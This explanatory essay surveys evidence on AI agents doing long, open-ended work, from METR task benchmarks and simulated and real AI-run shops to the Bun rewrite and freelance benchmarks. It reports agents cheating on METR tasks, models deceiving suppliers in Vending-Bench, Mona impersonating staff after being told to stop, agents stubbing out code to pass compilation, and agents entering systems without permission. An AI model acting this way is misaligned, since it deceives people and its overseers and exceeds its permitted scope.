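METR normally counts attempts in which the agent cheats as failures, but it doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. An agent that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure may underrate it. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

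The problem affected more than one model. According to Metavert, METR reviewed the supposedly successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and found that at least 16% were illegitimate.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and each has a clear definition of success that a program can score. Researchers can restart them as often as they like. An agent's commands usually have visible effects, and no customer or rival reacts to them. The length of an 8-hour task is the time a person would spend working on it, not waiting for a result. The rise in time horizons is therefore strong evidence that models can sustain longer work of this kind, but much weaker evidence that they can achieve goals whose results depend on other people and arrive months later.

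Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. At a given length, agents did worse on messier tasks, especially where feedback was unclear or they had to look for relevant information. However, performance rose at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves of the suite, and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is the best evidence in METR's data that the skill carries over, though even the messiest tasks were scored automatically and ended within days.

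A time horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. When METR gave outside contractors real tasks from its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. AI agents succeeded as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied across the task suite, an 8-hour task would take someone who already knew the project between about 27 minutes and 1.6 hours. A shopkeeper who has worked on the same street for ten years has a similar advantage from familiarity.

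A program can pass every automatic test and still be so hard to follow that its owners reject it. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. It also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *Featured Research* summarises METR's comparison of nine benchmarks, in which horizons in fields from mathematics to robotics and self-driving grew at broadly similar rates from very different starting levels.

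### Planning, carrying out and remembering

An agent can fail a long task because it plans badly, carries out a good plan badly, or forgets what it was doing. A success rate doesn't separate these causes, and each needs a different fix.

Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and attributed 12 to repeating an action that had already failed, 8 to giving up early and 4 to a poor plan or choice of tool. Of 32 failures by o1, OpenAI's later reasoning model, they attributed 2 to repetition, 16 to giving up early and 6 to poor planning or choice of tool. Both models therefore failed more often by repeating a failed action or giving up early than by planning poorly. Both are now old, and the comparison between them isn't quite even, because o1 solved more of the tasks and its failures came from harder ones.

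Developers can train persistence to some extent, as they did with KLong, but persistence is useful only if the agent notices when it has gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, cites evidence that without outside information, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it. A coding agent can get that information by running a test. An agent running a shop can count its stock, but it can't check in June whether it has ordered the right things for December.

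Chen, Wang and Qu also distinguish three properties that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can read at once, and whether a system keeps information from one session to the next. A model that can read only a little text at once can still get through a long task if its harness, the software around it, summarises the work along the way. A model that can read far more will still lose information between sessions if the system doesn't save it. They report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. They consider it an open problem to measure how much of an agent's long-range ability comes from the model and how much from the harness.

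At the earlier estimate of 18 million tokens a year, a shop agent that can read a million tokens at once would fill its context window in about 20 days. To last the year, it would have to summarise its records about 18 times. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a promise to a supplier, the promise would survive all 18 only 40% of the time. With a 99% chance per summary, it would survive 83% of the time. Writing the promise in a permanent file avoids the repeated summarising, but this works only if the agent identifies in January which details it will need in December, and looks them up then.

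## Shops and cafés run by AI agents

AI agents have been running real shops since early 2025. The best-documented cases all involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI agents behave when they run a business. The company started with a simulated vending machine, then helped Anthropic set up a small shop in its office, and in 2026 opened a store and a café with human staff.

### A vending machine in simulation

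In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the first version of the simulation, a language model runs a vending machine business. It can read and write emails, research products with a search engine, check its stock and bank balance, and save notes to search later. It gives instructions for physical work, such as filling the machine, to a second AI agent that plays a human helper.

Each of these jobs is easy, and the benchmark tests whether the agent keeps doing them sensibly over a long simulated period. According to Steel.dev, a site that summarises agent benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops about something irrelevant, and they rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context window was, and the agents could save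 unlimited notes. They probably failed to look up their notes or drew the wrong conclusions from them.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts one simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance, averaged over five or six runs. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's independent summary, *Vending-Bench 2*. The scores below for the newest models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026), and the last three scores come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

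| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |

The best balance nearly doubled during 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6's $8,017 to GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about four times as much, roughly $63,000, though no one has achieved this. In the original simulation, good models easily beat the human baseline, which was $844 according to IntuitionLabs.

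Newer models aren't always better at the task. Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5, and in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. Some gaps are too small to mean much. Claude Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, which is well within the stated margin of $2,094 on Opus 5's average.

Several of the high scorers were dishonest. Opus 5 made up bids from rival suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. It isn't clear how much the dishonesty helped. Opus 4.8 deceived nobody, as far as Andon Labs could find, and earned little, but it differs from the other models in more than honesty. In a version of the test where agents compete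 at the same location, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without deception, according to Distill Intelligence, which collects company news.

The agents may also behave differently because they know the business isn't real. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment on the grounds that the customers were part of the simulation. A real supplier could sue or stop delivering, and real customers could complain to the authorities, so agents could act very differently in a real business.

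### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent decided what to stock, set the prices, reordered goods and talked to customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, so they also played the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

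The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business. It did praise the agent for quickly finding suppliers of unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and for refusing requests for sensitive or harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to remember the request. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

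The largest single drop in the shop's value came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted them prices without first checking what the cubes cost.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

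On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next day it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic couldn't explain what had caused this or how the agent recovered.

### What improved in the second phase

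Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the business. It expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare.

Anthropic and Andon Labs had given the agent, Claudius, a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was a rule that made Claudius research a new product's price and delivery time before answering the customer. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic.

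Adding a manager was less useful. The companies made a second agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive, with the job of setting targets and approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so the two had many of the same weaknesses. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, did better, probably in part because it had a separate job.

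These results don't show how much each change contributed, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed over the same period. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of haggling, which would have raised profits even if the agent hadn't improved.

People still helped a great deal. Claudius couldn't make payments itself, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. Colleagues also stopped some of its plans. It was ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January, a type of contract that a 1958 US law forbids. After an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

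Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. They manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. The reporters wanted it to fail, so this is a measure of how it copes with hostile customers, not ordinary ones. But a shop doesn't need many hostile customers to have a problem. If a trick works 2% of the time, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds with probability

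1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

and a trick that has worked once can spread quickly among customers.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district run by an AI agent called Luna. The company gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's, Andon Labs itself obtained the permits and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent totals $270,000 over the lease and would alone use up Luna's budget in just over 13 months.

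Luna did much of what an owner would do to open a shop. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It chose the stock, which included board games, tote bags, candles and books about AI. It also interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that Luna's camera seemed to be off, Luna explained that it had no face.

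Running the shop day to day went less smoothly. Moneywise reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for the second day. Luna also once arranged for a technician to meet an Andon Labs employee at the shop early on a Sunday, when the employee wasn't due to work. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle, and it scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours until the staff discussed the problem with it.

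By late April, the shop had lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day. One worker for eight hours at, say, $20 an hour adds $160, which leaves $90 for electricity, insurance and everything else. The estimate is therefore reasonable only if the $500 is what remains after paying for the goods. If the goods cost half their selling price, the shop has to sell about $1,000 worth a day, or 40 purchases of $25.

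Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but hoped that better models would make the shop profitable before the lease ran out. By mid-August, rent alone had come to about $34,000. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an August entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the shop's losses as significant but gives no figure. The entry's text is AI-generated.

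That month, Luna dismissed a worker for being late to 17 of 23 shifts. It had written a policy on lateness and then forgotten it until a person reminded it, according to Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI manager had fired a person, but it also called the dismissal "a single event", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). People at the company were involved in the final decision. On another occasion, the shop couldn't complete a sale because Luna was offline.

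SFGate, a local news site, visited the shop in September. According to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays SFGate's report, the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. A single visit can't establish how many people usually come in, but the account fits the other reports of losses, and a shop that needs dozens of purchases a day shouldn't often be empty.

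### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini model. Baristas make the coffee, while Mona handles hiring, suppliers and stock. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that in May the café had taken more than $5,700 since opening but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. If that covers about three weeks, sales averaged about $270 a day, before rent, wages and ingredients. An undated summary by Distill Intelligence gives a similar sales figure of 44,000 Swedish kronor.

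Mona's purchases were odd. In the first week of stocking up, it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff explained this, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Andon Labs recounts, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that the baristas put its strangest orders on a shelf visible to customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

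Mona also sent emails to the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees, on the assumption that officials would answer a person faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But it recruited a barista without help, from the job advert to the phone interview and the offer, and the café passed a labour inspection.

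### Four kinds of failure

Anthropic didn't train Claudius to run a shop, and Luna and Mona also run on general-purpose models. None of these agents went through the kind of training that slow, unrepeatable results make difficult, so their records are mainly evidence of how far skills learned elsewhere carry over to an open goal. Those skills were enough for hiring, finding suppliers and, in the second phase of the office shop, mostly avoiding loss-making weeks, but not for making Andon Market profitable in its first months.

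Forgetting has the least to do with the three training limits. Luna wrote the lateness policy itself, and noticing that someone has been late 17 times in 23 shifts takes no business judgement. Developers can also train memory in short, repeatable episodes. For example, they can give an agent a rule at the start of a long record and test whether it applies the rule at the end. In the meantime, reminders and fixed procedures help, as they did in the office shop.

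Yielding to people probably has more to do with training. Anthropic suspects that models trained to be helpful make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of single answers, raters may favor an answer that grants a discount, because they don't subtract the shop's loss. Such ratings work well as a stand-in reward for conversation but badly for trade. A cube sold below cost loses money immediately, and developers could simulate customers who haggle and lie, so slow feedback isn't the main obstacle. The range of actions open to customers is still a problem, because nobody can list every trick in advance.

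Luna's choice of what to sell is the best example of the training limits, because the options were many and the feedback was slow. Luna could have stocked almost anything, and no program could have checked in April whether board games and candles would cover the rent by autumn. Other bad choices were much simpler. Mona only needed to ask one question about the kitchen before ordering eggs, and Claudius could have made $85 on soft drinks by accepting a customer's offer.

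Some difficulties arose because the agents lacked tools or legal standing. Claudius had no way to pay for goods. Luna and Mona can't legally employ anyone, so Andon Labs is the formal employer at both businesses, and when Luna cancels a shift, people sort out the pay. A human manager with the same restrictions would have some of the same trouble, and training wouldn't remove it. Mona used other people's names partly because it lacked legal standing, but doing so again after being told to stop was misconduct.

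These trials offer little evidence about irreversible mistakes, because people kept control of most irreversible decisions. Andon Labs signed the lease and guaranteed the workers' pay, and a person had to confirm each of Claudius's purchases. These precautions were sensible, but they exposed the agents to less risk than an owner would face.

### Comparison with ordinary new shops

Many shops run by people also lose money in their first months, because they pay for fittings and stock before they have regular customers. In the United States, roughly one in five new businesses closes within a year and about half close within five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If closures are spread evenly over the first year, about 92% of new businesses are still open after five months. Andon Market was also still open after five months, but it can stay open for as long as Andon Labs is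 willing to pay for it.

Its losses are also hard to compare with those of an ordinary shop. An owner who works behind the counter may take no wage at first, saving about $4,800 a month at $20 an hour, while Luna has to pay someone for every hour the shop is open. The location, which Luna didn't choose, is expensive. A person with the same budget and lease might have lost money as well.

Publicity distorts the evidence from these shops. News coverage brings in curious visitors, some to buy something and some to trick the agent. The press is also more likely to report strange orders than routine ones. The company benefits from the attention even if the shop never makes a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. Andon Labs says its café is a way to discover how agents fail before others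 rely on them unsupervised, not a commercial venture. Both descriptions could be true, and either would make profit less important than it is to an ordinary owner.

It is also unclear how much of the work the agents do themselves. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when tools break or strategy is unclear. Outsiders can't check this without a log that separates the agent's decisions from the company's. Andon Labs also intends to replace the model whenever a better one appears, so a full year's accounts may combine the decisions of several models.

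A shop run by a person would be a useful control. Andon Labs could rent a second shop nearby, give a person the same budget and staff, and keep the same model in charge of the first shop for a year. A modest difference in profit could still be luck, since detecting a difference of $10,000 a year took about 800 shops in the earlier example. The comparison would be more informative about everyday mistakes, such as missed shifts, unsellable stock and goods sold below cost, because a manager has hundreds of chances to make them in a single shop.

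## Paid projects, research, forecasting and computer networks

Two AI-run businesses and an office shop are too few to show which kinds of work agents find hardest. Digital work provides many more cases, which differ in how soon and how reliably anyone can judge the result. If the three training limits are what holds agents back, agents should do best where a program can check the work immediately and worst where success depends on what other people do months later.

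### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. By 2026 it consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that rewriting Bun in Rust would take three engineers about a year, during which they could do little else.

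*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner rewrote Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others saw only the changes and looked for reasons they were wrong, and another applied the corrections.

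This was possible because Bun's developers had already written tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with a failure had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody skipped or deleted any.

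Few large tasks have a search space as clear as this one's. The old program defines the right behaviour in nearly every case, the compiler lists the errors (about 16,000 at one stage), and a failed attempt wastes only computation. Even so, Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Early on, some agents also ran commands that disrupted other agents' work.

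The tests didn't catch everything. The new version had 19 known faults that the old one lacked, and the team has since fixed them all. In one case, a line that updated a list of files sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs, so the feature worked in the developers' version but broke in the one users would get.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product. Part of it is easy to confirm, since Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. The computation for the rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner says the choice of programming language used to be a one-way decision for a project like Bun. Cheap rewriting makes that choice easier to reverse, so an agent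 can sometimes reduce the problem of irreversible outcomes for the people it works for.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Breaking into a computer network also gives quick, clear feedback, because an attempt to open an account or read a file either works or fails. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

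The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the institute's other simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance, and it needn't reflect a large change in skill. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need 96.3% per step to finish three times in ten and 98.4% to finish six times in ten.

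The simulation had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. In a well-defended network, an alarm could end the attack and close the way in, which would make it a trap in the sense used earlier. If each step carried a 5% chance of discovery, the attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. The institute therefore says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In 2026, agents under test also entered real organisations' systems without permission.

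### Forecasts, trades and donations

Forecasting shows that events can be slow while practice is fast. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal tournament called the Metaculus Cup, and an AI system has now won one for the first time. Entrants give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the answers are known. One common rule for such scores, the Brier score, is

(*p* − *o*)²

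where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who says 100% averages 0.30. Exaggerating therefore makes the average score worse, which makes this a much safer reward than a shop's first-month sales.

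Developers can also avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a model to forecast events that have already happened. If the model's training text ends in January, they can ask it about thousands of events from February to June and score each new version's answers immediately. The model must not see the outcomes before it answers, which is hard to guarantee if it can search the web.

This works because a forecast usually doesn't change what happens. An election result is enough to score any probability a forecaster might have given, but a shop's accounts show results only for the prices it charged. An agent could therefore become good at predicting which shops will close without learning what would have saved them. One tournament win is also limited evidence of skill, since a season has only so many questions and someone would come first even by chance.

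Luck is a bigger problem in live trading contests, in which a few language models trade and the organisers rank them by profit, because profit is an extremely noisy score. Judged by the three limits alone, trading should be fairly easy to learn, because a trader mostly chooses what to buy or sell and how much, prices change within seconds, and a developer can replay old prices as often as necessary.

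Suppose six models with no skill trade independently, and each one's return has a standard deviation of 50% a year. Over one month the standard deviation is about 14%, so the best of the six will be up by about 18% on average, even though none of them can trade well. Even an excellent trader, whose average yearly gain equals the standard deviation, would need about four years for that average to reach twice its standard error. Testing models on old prices provides more data, but it can't show how other traders would have reacted, and the models' training data may include what happened next.

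Persuasion allows a much wider choice of actions, because a speaker can say anything, but the result can arrive within one conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured persuasion partly by real donations. AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money.

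This is a real result rather than somebody's opinion of the pitch. A developer could also run many such conversations at once, each with a new person. The finding suggests that a wide choice of actions is a smaller obstacle when feedback is quick and the agent can try again. But a donation made on the spot doesn't show whether the donor will regret it or give again next year, and both matter to a charity or shop that depends on regular supporters.

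### Freelance projects

A person can judge an architect's drawing or a short animation in minutes, but no program can do so reliably. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used human judgements to test agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. Each project consists of the client's instructions, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 categories, including product design, game development and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100.

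Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues had tried scoring the work with a detailed checklist for each project, but an agent could satisfy the checklist and still produce something that looked amateurish. The judges took 11 minutes on average and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

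In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on only six projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. Many failures were basic. Across the agents, 35.7% of submissions were incomplete, such as an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. Agents did best on sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

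Scores have since risen quickly, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard, as it stood in July 2026:

| Agent | Projects accepted | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, first version tested | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished, according to The Decoder. The leaderboard doesn't include margins of error. If the projects are treated as a random sample, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 4.6 points either way. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore probably real, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

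Some of the rise comes from better working conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that the three newest models had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. They could spend $50 each, or $150 for Fable 5, up from the original limit of $30. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The center says this review improved results but doesn't say by how much.

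The center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent, which would give freelance work the kind of cheap checker that code has. It adjusted the agent's overall strictness until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched people's, at about 3%, then applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Smallest possible share of the AI judge's acceptances that people rejected |
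|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 | 43 of 240 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 45 of 240 | 56% |

The last column assumes that the AI judge accepted everything that people accepted, so the true shares could be higher. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would mostly reward work that a client would turn down. The picture of a redesigned bathroom that GPT-5.5 presented in one project was attractive, but it came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice, and current agents are weak at operating such programs. The AI judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing them than for deciding which work is good enough.

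The index leaves out much of what makes goals open. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work that can't be evaluated without waiting, such as improving a website's position in search results. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on this index and two similar ones to correlate with practical usefulness. They add that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job.

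Epoch AI tried to test something closer to a whole job by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier attempt by one of its researchers, AI had failed every task. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A report that meets two thirds of the criteria may still need a person to redo much of it, so this score doesn't mean that 65% of the work was usable.

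A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Unlike freelance projects with complete instructions, these tasks require an agent to find out what colleagues already know and want. Part of the difficulty may therefore be missing information, which would also slow a new employee.

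### Research questions

In AI research, a program can check whether code runs and whether a new method scores higher on a benchmark, but it can less easily check whether an experiment answers the question or whether the answer was worth having. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both case studies. The outcome was similar when GPT-5.6 Sol tried one of the questions.

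Good engineering with unconvincing results is what we would expect from the training limits. But there were only two cases, and the judges had already spent a long time working on the same questions themselves. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with papers by people who had the same question and budget, without telling the judges who wrote which.

AI companies describe a similar division in their own research. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that agents in its research organisation put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. People still set the priorities and judged the results. The ratio measures effort, so extra days spent on failed experiments would raise it just as much.

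The clearest achievements in OpenAI's update had results that could be measured or checked. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to cut the cost of running the company's models for customers by 20%, and engineers can measure that cost soon after they change the software. OpenAI also claimed that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. If the claim is correct, the problem was easier for AI than some ordinary research projects, perhaps because it has a definite answer and a proof is much easier to check than to find.

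OpenAI has also published a chart of its models' performance on its own research tasks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads it as flat, although the same models improved rapidly on many benchmarks. A flat line fits the view that skill at easily checked tasks carries over poorly to research. It could also mean the remaining tasks depend on something a better model doesn't provide, such as knowledge of an earlier failed experiment that nobody wrote down. Results from one company's tasks aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

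### More code, but not more downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools changed software work, using measures that ranged from the quickest, coding activity, to the slowest, downloads. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and there was no matching rise in downloads. If both increases applied to the same programmers, each release would involve up to 2.2 times as much coding activity as before.

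Each measure is harder to check with a test suite than the one before. An automated test shows immediately whether new code runs, but a person has to decide whether a set of changes is ready to release, and thousands of strangers decide whether to download it. Slow, open-ended feedback would therefore produce a drop like this from one measure to the next.

But other causes would produce it too, even if AI wrote perfect code. If people have to review every change before a release, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue for review. Demand for a particular kind of software may hardly grow when there is more of it, so 30% more releases could compete for the same number of downloads. Some of the extra code may also be for small tools that nobody meant to distribute widely.

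### Where the pattern breaks down

From Bun to research, success falls roughly as the work becomes harder to check. The freelance projects fit this pattern less well when compared with one another. On METR's software tasks, agents succeed less often when the work takes people longer, but the center found that success on longer freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly. Project length isn't one of the three training limits, so this result is more of a problem for time horizons than for the limits.

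The limits explain less well which types of work agents fail at. A skilled professional can quickly write down the notes of a recorded piece of music, and the task has a fairly definite right answer, but the center says that current models can't do it. They can finish some digital art in minutes, although no program can judge whether art is good. In these cases, success seems to depend on how well the models handle sound and images. Mazeika and colleagues likewise trace many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when it involves moving pictures or interactive graphics. Better perception could fix that even if feedback came no sooner.

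Differences in training effort are another possible explanation. The web contains a vast amount of code, AI companies employ programmers who use coding agents every day, and coding is a large market for them. Far fewer people would pay for an agent that designs engagement rings, one of the projects in the index. But the limits also influence where developers put their effort, since much of it goes into tasks that are easy to practice and score. Still, the best freelance score rose sixfold in less than a year, which suggests that many of the early failures didn't come from fundamental limits.

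Spending also differs. At about 2,000 hours a year each, Sumner's three engineers would have worked about 6,000 hours, and the 240 freelance projects together took professionals slightly longer. Spending on Fable 5 was limited to $36,000 across all the freelance projects, while the Bun rewrite used $165,000 of computation for work that would take people a similar time. An engineer also watched the Bun agents and corrected their methods, whereas the freelance agents got only a set of instructions. Differences in money and supervision could therefore explain some of the gap between a finished rewrite and a 16% success rate on the freelance projects.

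The cases also weren't chosen at random. Sumner published an account of a project that worked, and the owner of a large program would have been less likely to describe a failed attempt to rewrite it in detail. There are hardly any cases with slow feedback. Freelance work that takes months to judge is missing from the index because the researchers couldn't score it in a practical time, so slow feedback limits what they can measure as well as what developers can train.

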